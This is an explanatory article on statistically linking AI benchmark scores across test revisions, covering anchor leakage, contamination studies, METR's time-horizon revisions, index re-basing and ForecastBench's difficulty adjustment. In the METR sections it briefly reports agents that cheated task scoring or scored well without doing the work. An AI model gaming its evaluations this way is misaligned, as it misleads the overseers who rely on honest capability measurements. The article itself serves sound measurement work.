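The analyst finds the anchors 1.3 logits easier than the new items' scale would suggest, when the true figure is 1.0, and adds 1.3 to everything in round 2. This puts the new items' difficulty at 1.3 instead of 1.0 and the new model's ability at 1.8 instead of 1.5. The new model's reported lead over the best round 1 model is therefore 0.8 logits instead of 0.5. Its 62% score on the new items still matches the prediction from these wrong estimates exactly, because the errors in difficulty and ability cancel.

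The standard error doesn't change either, since adding 0.3 to every shift doesn't change their spread. If only some of the anchors leak, the spread grows and the analyst may notice. But if 14 of 20 have leaked, the six clean ones will look like outliers, and dropping them makes the link worse.

Leakage also accumulates faster than ordinary link error. Over nine links, independent errors of 0.07 logits combine to about 0.2, because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. A leak of 0.3 logits at every link adds up to 2.7, because leaks only make anchors easier.

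School exams have a milder form of this problem, because a student might see a few old questions while a language model can train on all of them. Moses lists how test takers prepare among the conditions that affect a link but that test developers don't directly control.

### How LiveBench and LiveCodeBench replace their questions

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench favor new questions over a stable link between rounds. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) introduced LiveBench and planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole test would be replaced in about six months. They delay publishing the newest questions and add harder versions of tasks as models improve.

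Visitors to the leaderboard can view each release separately. Under the original plan, two consecutive releases would share about five sixths of their questions, which is more overlap than TIMSS has. In principle, that is plenty for linking scores between releases, but the repeated questions are the ones that have been public longest.

LiveCodeBench, introduced by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), keeps its old problems and labels each with its publication date. The first release had 400 programming problems, published between May 2023 and March 2024, and the sixth had 1,055, extending to April 2025. Scores on the first and sixth releases are averages over different sets of problems, so a fair comparison needs the same range of dates. The leaderboard lets visitors choose the range and flags models that may have trained on some of the problems in it.

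Jain and colleagues found early evidence of leakage in one DeepSeek model, whose scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around when its training data ended. Other models' scores stayed fairly steady over the same months, so leakage is a better explanation than the later problems being harder.

Limiting each model to problems newer than its training data also leaves fewer usable anchors, and the stricter the limit, the fewer remain. Models from 2024 and 2026 can both attempt the newest problems, but the 2024 model's original score came from problems that the 2026 model may have seen.

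### Old questions against fresh ones

The size of the leak depends on the test and the model, and most measurements mix it with other effects. The cleanest way to measure it is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

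*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose problems appear online soon after each sitting. After using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years, the researchers estimated that most models' 2024 scores were 10 to 20 points too high. For a model whose real level is 60%, 15 extra points add about 0.7 logits, more than twice the leak in the example above. The exact size of the inflation is uncertain because each edition has only 30 problems and human results are an imperfect guide to what models find hard.

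In software, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave models a description of a bug and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them any of the code. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside that benchmark. The second figure is well above zero because models can guess some file names from the description. The 23-point gap suggests that models had memorised much about the benchmark's projects, though not necessarily the bug fixes.

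SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has both public tasks and private ones from companies' own code. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. These gaps are roughly 0.5 and 0.3 logits, but they are a poor measure of leakage because the private tasks come from different programs and may be harder. The same caution applies to METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete and also has both public and private tasks.

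A leak of 0.3 logits is therefore realistic for a public test, and some leaks are probably larger. But for linking one round to the next, the variation in leakage between models matters more than the average, because analysts can't subtract a standard allowance if leakage adds 8 points to one model's score and nothing to another's.

### Keeping the anchors secret

The obvious remedy is to keep the anchor questions secret. Testers could then replace the rest of the test as often as they liked and still compare results across rounds. The secret set could also be small, since even 80 items would bring the link error down to a few hundredths of a logit once enough models had taken them.

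Its main weakness, as with ARC Prize's Semi-Private set, is that testers have to send the questions to the companies whose models they test, and can't check whether the companies keep them. Sculley and colleagues' strict rule would treat the set as leaked after the first run. That is probably too pessimistic after one run, because the company receives the questions without the answers and would have to find them in a vast amount of other traffic. But the risk grows with every model tested, and a set used for three years may have gone through the same company's servers dozens of times. Models with downloadable weights don't pose this problem, because testers can run them on their own machines.

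Testers could look for such leaks by holding some anchors in reserve. They would write 160 items together, assign them at random to two halves, and use only one half at first. After a year or two, they would give the newest models both halves. Because the assignment was random, the halves should be about equally hard, and a clearly higher score on the used half would point to leakage. Once used, the reserve is no longer fresh, and a small leak would be hard to see. If a model gets about 50% of the items right, the difference between its scores on the two 80-item halves has a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 7 points that a 0.3-logit leak would add. Averaging over several models would help only if they differed in which items they found hard.

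Keeping anchors secret doesn't prevent saturation either. An item that models get right 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information about their ability as one they get right half the time. If scores rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, anchors chosen to suit one year's models may be nearly useless for the next year's. The set should start with items of widely varying difficulty, including some that no current model can solve.

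Eventually the testers have to replace the anchors as well. Rothman reports that NAEP's investigators recommended counting a new item towards the long-term trend only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The first time, testers use the older anchors to place the item on the existing scale, and the second time they check whether it has stayed there. An AI leaderboard could do the same, as long as new anchors were introduced while the old ones still separated the best models.

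A frozen set also makes the trend depend on what its writers thought worth testing at the time. NAEP's main and long-term assessments have sometimes disagreed, and Kolen cites a period when the main one showed greater relative gains in high-school writing. He favours two of the designs he reviews. One keeps a separate trend test and updates it in small steps. The other uses a single test and runs the old and new versions side by side whenever it changes. The second may suit AI leaderboards better, because testers can give both versions to the same models and can use a model that finished training before the anchors leaked to detect the leak.

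## Re-running old models on a revised test

Testers who can't trust repeated questions can use anchor models instead. Suppose three old models score as follows on the old and new versions of a test:

| Anchor model | Old version | New version | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | −1.0 |
| B | 73% | 52% | −0.9 |
| C | 88% | 71% | −1.1 |

The new version is about 1.0 logit harder, so the testers add 1.0 to every ability they measure on it. A new model that scores 75% on the new version would have scored about 89% on the old one.

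As with anchor items, dividing the spread of the changes by the square root of their number gives a rough standard error, here 0.06 logits. Using more anchor models makes the link more precise, but several models from one company may share the same strengths and so add less precision than the same number of unrelated models.

This link requires the same harness, the same weights, and a revision that makes the test harder by the same amount for weak and strong models. Items must therefore keep the same order of difficulty from one generation of models to the next. If a revision adds tasks that need a web browser, a model trained without browsing might drop by two logits and a recent one by half a logit. The average of the two drops would be wrong for both models, and nobody could know which of them the next new model will resemble.

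### How anchor models fail

Companies withdraw old models, usually within a few years, and testers can no longer run them. Companies also change models without changing the models' names. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. OpenAI's March 2023 version answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the June version 51%. An analyst who used "GPT-4" as an anchor on this task would have concluded that the questions had become 1.6 logits harder in three months. Testers can avoid such changes by using a dated version of a model, but only until the company withdraws it.

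Old models that score close to zero on the new version, as with ARC-AGI-3, are of little use for comparing the two versions. On 100 items, a score of 50% has a standard error of 0.2 logits, while a score of 2% has one of 0.7. The problem is harder to notice on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options scores about 25% however hard the questions are. If a revision reduces old models to guessing, their scores will understate how much harder the test became, and new models will be underrated.

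A frozen model's knowledge also becomes outdated. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) studied this in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using Daily Oracle, a test that generates questions from each day's news. Between 2020 and 2024, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell by roughly a fifth on true-or-false questions and a tenth on multiple-choice ones. Accuracy still declined when the models could look up earlier news articles. Those models are now several generations old, but newer models also become outdated once they are frozen.

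If an anchor model's score drops from 65% to 55% because its knowledge is out of date, an analyst will think the questions have become 0.4 logits harder and will add 0.4 to the ability of every new model. An ageing anchor model therefore exaggerates progress, as a leaked anchor item does. The problem is most serious for tests about current events, such as the forecasting tournaments in which Metaculus has kept an unchanged GPT-4o bot, and less serious for self-contained programming tasks.

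### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has published an unusually detailed record of re-running old models. It gives AI agents a suite of software tasks and compares their success with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its current figures, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of a task at which the model should succeed half the time. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

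$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns logits into probabilities. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

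The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

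If $\beta$ is the same for every model, the formula is the Rasch model with ability $\beta \ln h$ and difficulty $\beta \ln t$, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people instead of estimating it from the models' results. In principle, this means METR doesn't need old models to link one version of the suite to the next. If human time measured difficulty for models perfectly, METR could replace the whole suite and every model's horizon would stay the same apart from chance. Re-running old models on a revised suite can test that assumption.

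### Time Horizon 1.1

METR re-ran old models on a revised test suite in January 2026. The revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which leaves 102 unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

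METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its original 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and METR left out other models because they were far from the frontier when released. Each evaluation also takes one to two weeks by METR's estimate, and involves about a thousand runs, frequent restarts, and human checks for agents that cheated the scoring.

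These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weakest models' horizons fell on the new suite and the stronger models' rose, which widened the gap between them. If the new suite had only been harder or easier for its stated task lengths, every horizon would have changed by about the same factor. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. OpenAI released the two models about 640 days apart, so re-running the same two models cut the doubling time between them from 159 days to 109.

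That pair is the most extreme in the table, but the trend across all the models moved in the same direction. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Some of this change may come from the choice of models, since METR fitted the old and new trends to overlapping but different sets.

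Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but this is a weak test of whether the two suites agree. METR calculates those intervals by resampling its tasks, so they show how far a horizon might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their results should differ by less than the intervals allow.

*Time Horizon 1.1* also reports a longer trend, from 2019 onwards, whose doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with new ones for later models. The unchanged doubling time is therefore not independent evidence that the revision had no effect on the long-run pace. If those three horizons had also halved, the period would contain nearly 14 doublings instead of nearly 13, and the doubling time would be around 180 days. They may well have changed less, because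 all the added tasks came from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. The early models succeed mostly on a separate set of tasks that take people seconds.

### New tasks or new software

METR had changed its harness at the same time as its tasks, moving from Vivaria, which it built itself, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. Re-running old models on the new suite in the new software mixes the two changes together. To separate them, METR ran some models in all four combinations. These are their 50% time horizons in minutes:

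| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it by 17% on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third when METR changed only the software, by about a third when it changed only the tasks, and by only a little more when it changed both, so there is no unique way to divide the total fall between the two causes.

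METR also compared the two programs, Vivaria and Inspect, task by task on the old suite, using five models. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. The other three showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect.

METR concluded that the horizons changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, and that the new software had a relatively small effect. The 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this, because METR had run that model on the new tasks in the old software before OpenAI withdrew it. The conclusion is less certain for the November 2023 version, since GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell so much when only the software changed.

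METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If the added short tasks are harder for models than their human times suggest, weak models' horizons will fall. If the added long tasks are easier for models than their human times suggest, or if those times are overestimates, strong models' horizons will rise.

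Difficulty also seems to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

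This may be part of the reason GPT-4's horizon was so unstable. Both versions were in the flat region, where a small change in success can correspond to a large change in task length.

Reanalysing the same tasks has had a smaller effect on the trend than changing them did. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and included attempts in which people failed. Counting the failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47% longer, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor also multiplies all the horizons by that factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks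 look too short compared with easy ones and could change the trend.

### When few tasks are hard enough

By February 2026 the new suite was already too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". The suite had only about 230 tasks to cover task lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took people longer than 30 hours.

METR's original data also had a shortage of suitable tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of its tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its models' horizons by training for a few kinds of work, perhaps without meaning to.

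With few hard tasks, the estimates depend heavily on how analysts fit the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a strong penalty on steep curves (a technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks for strong models and tended to move it towards shorter tasks for weak ones, so progress looked faster than it was. According to a note METR published later that month, the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

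The note reports a check on Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Counting its few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered that horizon to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better.

The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon got shorter. The shape of the fitted curve explains both changes. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls slowly on long tasks, which are too few to correct it, so it crosses 50% later. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could be steeper.

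METR's note tries many other curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. To compare the curves, the note removes each family of similar tasks in turn, fits each curve to the remaining tasks, and predicts the results on the removed ones. The most accurate predictions came from a curve with the same slope for every model, which puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours. The difference between 8 hours and 12 is about 0.6 of a doubling, or about 11 weeks at a pace of one doubling every 131 days.

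The choice of tasks can affect the results as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The evidence is against contamination as the explanation. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Almost all of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. These four tasks, out of 228, had a large effect because few others were near the limit of the model's ability.

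The human times are a further source of error. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing anyone are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that appear longest, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though that range is very uncertain according to the note. The correction would have little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so it would also make recent progress look slower.

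METR's author still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative. She had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but a model released in February already reached about 12.

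### Beyond the range of the suite

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

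Re-running the oldest models doesn't help here, because they would fail nearly all tasks of that length. METR needed harder tasks and recent models that fail some of them. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit without writing more hard tasks. It judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of additional information from Anthropic.

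METR then relied more on other kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic had supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported in November that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on a single task, speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. Such evidence can support a judgement about one new model, but it doesn't produce another point on the earlier scale. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks is an indirect alternative, since it can be mapped to time horizons.

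METR published an updated chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities in AI research and development. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

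The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgement, where models did less well. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for both kinds of task would hide this difference. If METR had added many open-ended tasks to its main suite, the newest models' horizons might have dropped even if their programming ability hadn't changed.

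Newsroom America also says METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. The original result, published in March 2025, was seven months. Four months is close to the revised suite's 131-day figure, but that figure covers only models since 2023. A reader who compared seven months with four without knowing about the revision would think progress had accelerated more than METR's measurements support.

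### Re-basing an index

METR published the old and new horizons side by side, with the data. When a publisher changes an index and reports only the new numbers, readers have to work out the change themselves. Artificial Analysis has often *re-based* its Intelligence Index, which means changing the contents or scale of the index so that the same model gets a different number.

According to a January 2026 study, the index had three named versions and at least five further, unannounced re-basings from 2024 to that month. The study used the same method as re-running anchor models, comparing the same models' scores before and after each change. The median ratio of new score to old ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. At a ratio of 0.56, a model that had scored 50 would score 28.

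The danger is greatest for anyone who records scores as they come out. Suppose an analyst records a score of 60 for the best model in spring. The company re-bases the index in summer with a ratio of 0.56, and a new model scores 45 in autumn. The analyst's record shows a 15-point drop, but the new model would have scored about 80 on the old scale. Several small re-basings can have as large an effect as a big one. For example, five with a ratio of 0.88 would reduce a score of 60 to about 32.

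Dividing by the median ratio is only a rough correction. Replacing one test in the index changes each model's score by an amount that depends on its results on both the old test and the new one. The same ratio also corresponds to different changes in logits at different score levels. A fall from 80% to 70% and one from 40% to 35% both have a ratio of 0.875, but the first is a fall of 0.54 logits and the second 0.21. The median ratio from models already on the list may not fit a new model that is stronger than all of them.

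The index reached version 5 in October 2026. A trend that spans this change should use scores from a single version. If the company has not re-run an older model on that version, the model can be included only by estimating a converted score, which adds the conversion's error to the error already in the original score. Anyone who saves a score should also record the version number and date, because the index has sometimes changed without a new version number.

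## Adjusting scores for the difficulty of each question: ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, runs a leaderboard called ForecastBench. Because forecasting questions expire, the institute issues new ones every two weeks. It estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores to match, rather than trying to make every set equally hard.

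*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the leaderboard, and the institute revised it in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the revised version, in which each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates 250 of them from public datasets by filling in templates. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. The other 250 come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where many people bet on events or estimate their probability. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

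Entrants give a probability for each question, and the institute updates the scores every night as the answers become known. A dataset question can cover up to eight dates, so many more dataset forecasts than market forecasts have resolved, but the two types count equally in the overall score.

The institute keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline board is for language models without tools or extra information. The tournament board also accepts systems that search the web or combine several models, and its entrants see the market's probability for each market question. That probability is usually ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

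The human entry on the tournament board dates from July 2024, when about 40 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. The institute still compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast from that round.

### Why raw averages mislead

ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

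$$b = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster's average score depends heavily on the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who knows an event's true probability $q$, and nothing more, will average $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Two forecasters who know the odds equally well could therefore have scores that differ by a factor of about five, only because one answered questions about rare events.

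Scores on ForecastBench depend much more on the question than on the forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variation in scores to differences between questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026), which tested seven models on 40 ForecastBench questions, attributes 77% of the variation to the question and 3.2% to the model. The model's share would probably have been larger with weaker models included, since all seven were fairly capable.

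This wouldn't matter if everyone answered the same questions, but most of the superforecasters' questions had resolved before a model released in 2026 could answer them.

### The adjustment, step by step

For dataset questions, the institute uses a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats the Brier score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and a remainder:

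$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Better forecasters have a lower $\alpha$, and harder questions have a higher $\gamma$. The software chooses the values that make the squared remainders as small as possible, much as economists do when they divide wages between workers and firms. It then subtracts each question's difficulty from the score and adds back a constant, $C$, which is the average difficulty of all the questions:

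$$b^{\text{adj}}_{ij} = b_{ij} - \gamma_j + C$$

As Murphy explains, the constant puts a forecaster who always says 50% back at 0.25.

Suppose a panel of people answered two questions in 2024, model B answered two in 2026, and model A answered all four. These are their Brier scores:

| | 2024, first | 2024, second | 2026, first | 2026, second | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – | 0.10 |
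| Model A | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Model B | – | – | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Model B comes out 0.02 better than the panel when we compare each with model A on the questions they shared, although the panel's raw average is far better. The panel beat model A by 0.04, and model B beat it by 0.06. The fixed-effects model gives the same result. If we set model A's $\alpha$ to zero, the four difficulties are model A's own scores, which average 0.18. The adjusted averages are then 0.14 for the panel, 0.18 for model A and 0.12 for model B.

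This works only if model A was equally good in both years. Suppose its knowledge was out of date by 2026, which added 0.03 to its score on each question. An up-to-date model A would have scored 0.14 and 0.24, so model B would have beaten it by only 0.03, and the panel would have been slightly ahead of model B.

To limit this problem, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves stale models out of its difficulty estimates. In the code for its *ForecastBench Stability Analysis*, a model becomes stale 365 days after its release.

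For market questions on the tournament board, the institute doesn't need other entrants to estimate difficulty. It uses the market's own Brier score, where $m_j$ is the market's probability on the day forecasts are due:

$$\gamma_j = (m_j - o_j)^2$$

If the market gives an event a 10% chance, a forecaster says 20%, and the event happens, the forecaster's raw score is a poor 0.64. The market's is 0.81, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.17 before the institute adds the constant. At this stage, a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market, and anyone who submits the market's probability gets zero.

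New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the board, because early rankings depend too much on which questions happen to resolve first. The institute chose this period by comparing models' rankings from their first weeks with their rankings over a longer record. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a web forum, reports that the correlation between the two levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9 for market questions. After 50 days, about 70% of the entrants in the top quarter will stay there.

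### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a transformed score, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it from the average Brier score $\bar b$:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\bar b}\right)$$

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, one who always says 50% scores 50, and a Brier score of 0.09 converts to 70. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that didn't would have an index of only 51, despite favoring the correct outcome every time.

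Reproducing the published numbers requires following the institute's order of calculation, which averages the Brier scores first and then takes the square root. In April 2026, the superforecasters scored 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Their overall index was 70.9, whereas the simple average of the two scores is 72.1.

The square root has a small theoretical drawback. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. When a reader questioned whether the index was also strictly proper, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it wasn't and published an addendum explaining why this doesn't affect the ranking.

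### How well the adjustment works

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters, whose true ability it knew. According to Dominus, who cites the institute's methodology document, the difficulty-adjusted ranking of these forecasters had a rank correlation of 0.91 with their true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by raw Brier score. Two other methods of scoring forecasters against a reference had correlations of 0.81 and 0.78.

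This is good evidence that the adjustment beats raw averages when entrants answer different questions, but weaker evidence about trends, because a rank correlation only measures whether forecasters are in the right order. A leaderboard can get the order nearly right and still be wrong about how much forecasters improved from one year to the next. The result also depends on how closely the simulated questions and forecasters resemble the real ones.

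The adjustment assumes that a harder question is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus checked this with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives the average forecaster too much credit on questions the market got badly wrong.

The superforecasters might have benefited from this, since their questions were harder than usual. The market's Brier score was 0.100 on their questions and 0.077 across the whole pool. But strong forecasters' results follow the market's more closely than average forecasters' results do. Using only strong forecasters, Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix of questions would improve the superforecasters' average by just 0.0006.

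Results from two rounds in the autumn of 2025 show how much can depend on the choice of link. Murphy compared several systems on 100 market questions from each round, using the Brier Index without a difficulty adjustment. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had entered only the first of these rounds, and Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, only the second:

| | 26 October | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 81.4 | 81.6 |
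| Murphy's system | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 81.0 |

If the market price is used as the link, the two rounds were about equally hard, and Foresight-32B did slightly better than Grok because it came closer to the market. If Murphy's system is used instead, the November questions were much easier and Foresight-32B did nearly four points worse than Grok. Neither entrant differed significantly from the market, so luck may explain much of the disagreement. On ForecastBench's own adjusted scale in April 2026, the two entrants scored almost the same on market questions, at 75.2 and 74.9.

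### A falling score for unchanged forecasts

The constant $C$ is an average over all resolved questions, so it changes every night as new ones resolve. If the market did badly on the new ones, $C$ rises and every entrant's published index falls.

The superforecasters' record shows the effect clearly because their forecasts have not changed since July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003. Their adjusted score before adding the constant is the difference, −0.0173. According to Dominus, their published index nevertheless fell by 4.7 points in four months:

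| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score before the constant | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Murphy gives the same formula and reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, with the superforecasters at 80.3 on 56 market questions. Dominus calculated the April constant backwards from that score, so it is not an independent check. For August, Dominus worked out a constant of 0.0768 from the published index, close to the average difficulty of 0.0769 in the institute's data file. This match is the best evidence for the explanation, although both figures come from Dominus alone. One more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, which shifted their adjusted score very slightly.

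The superforecasters' overall score also changed between the institute's own posts. Their adjusted Brier score was 0.081 in October 2025, according to Bastani and colleagues, and 0.086 in March 2026, according to Kučinskas and colleagues. Some of that change may come from newly resolved questions in the July 2024 set and from revised estimates of dataset difficulty.

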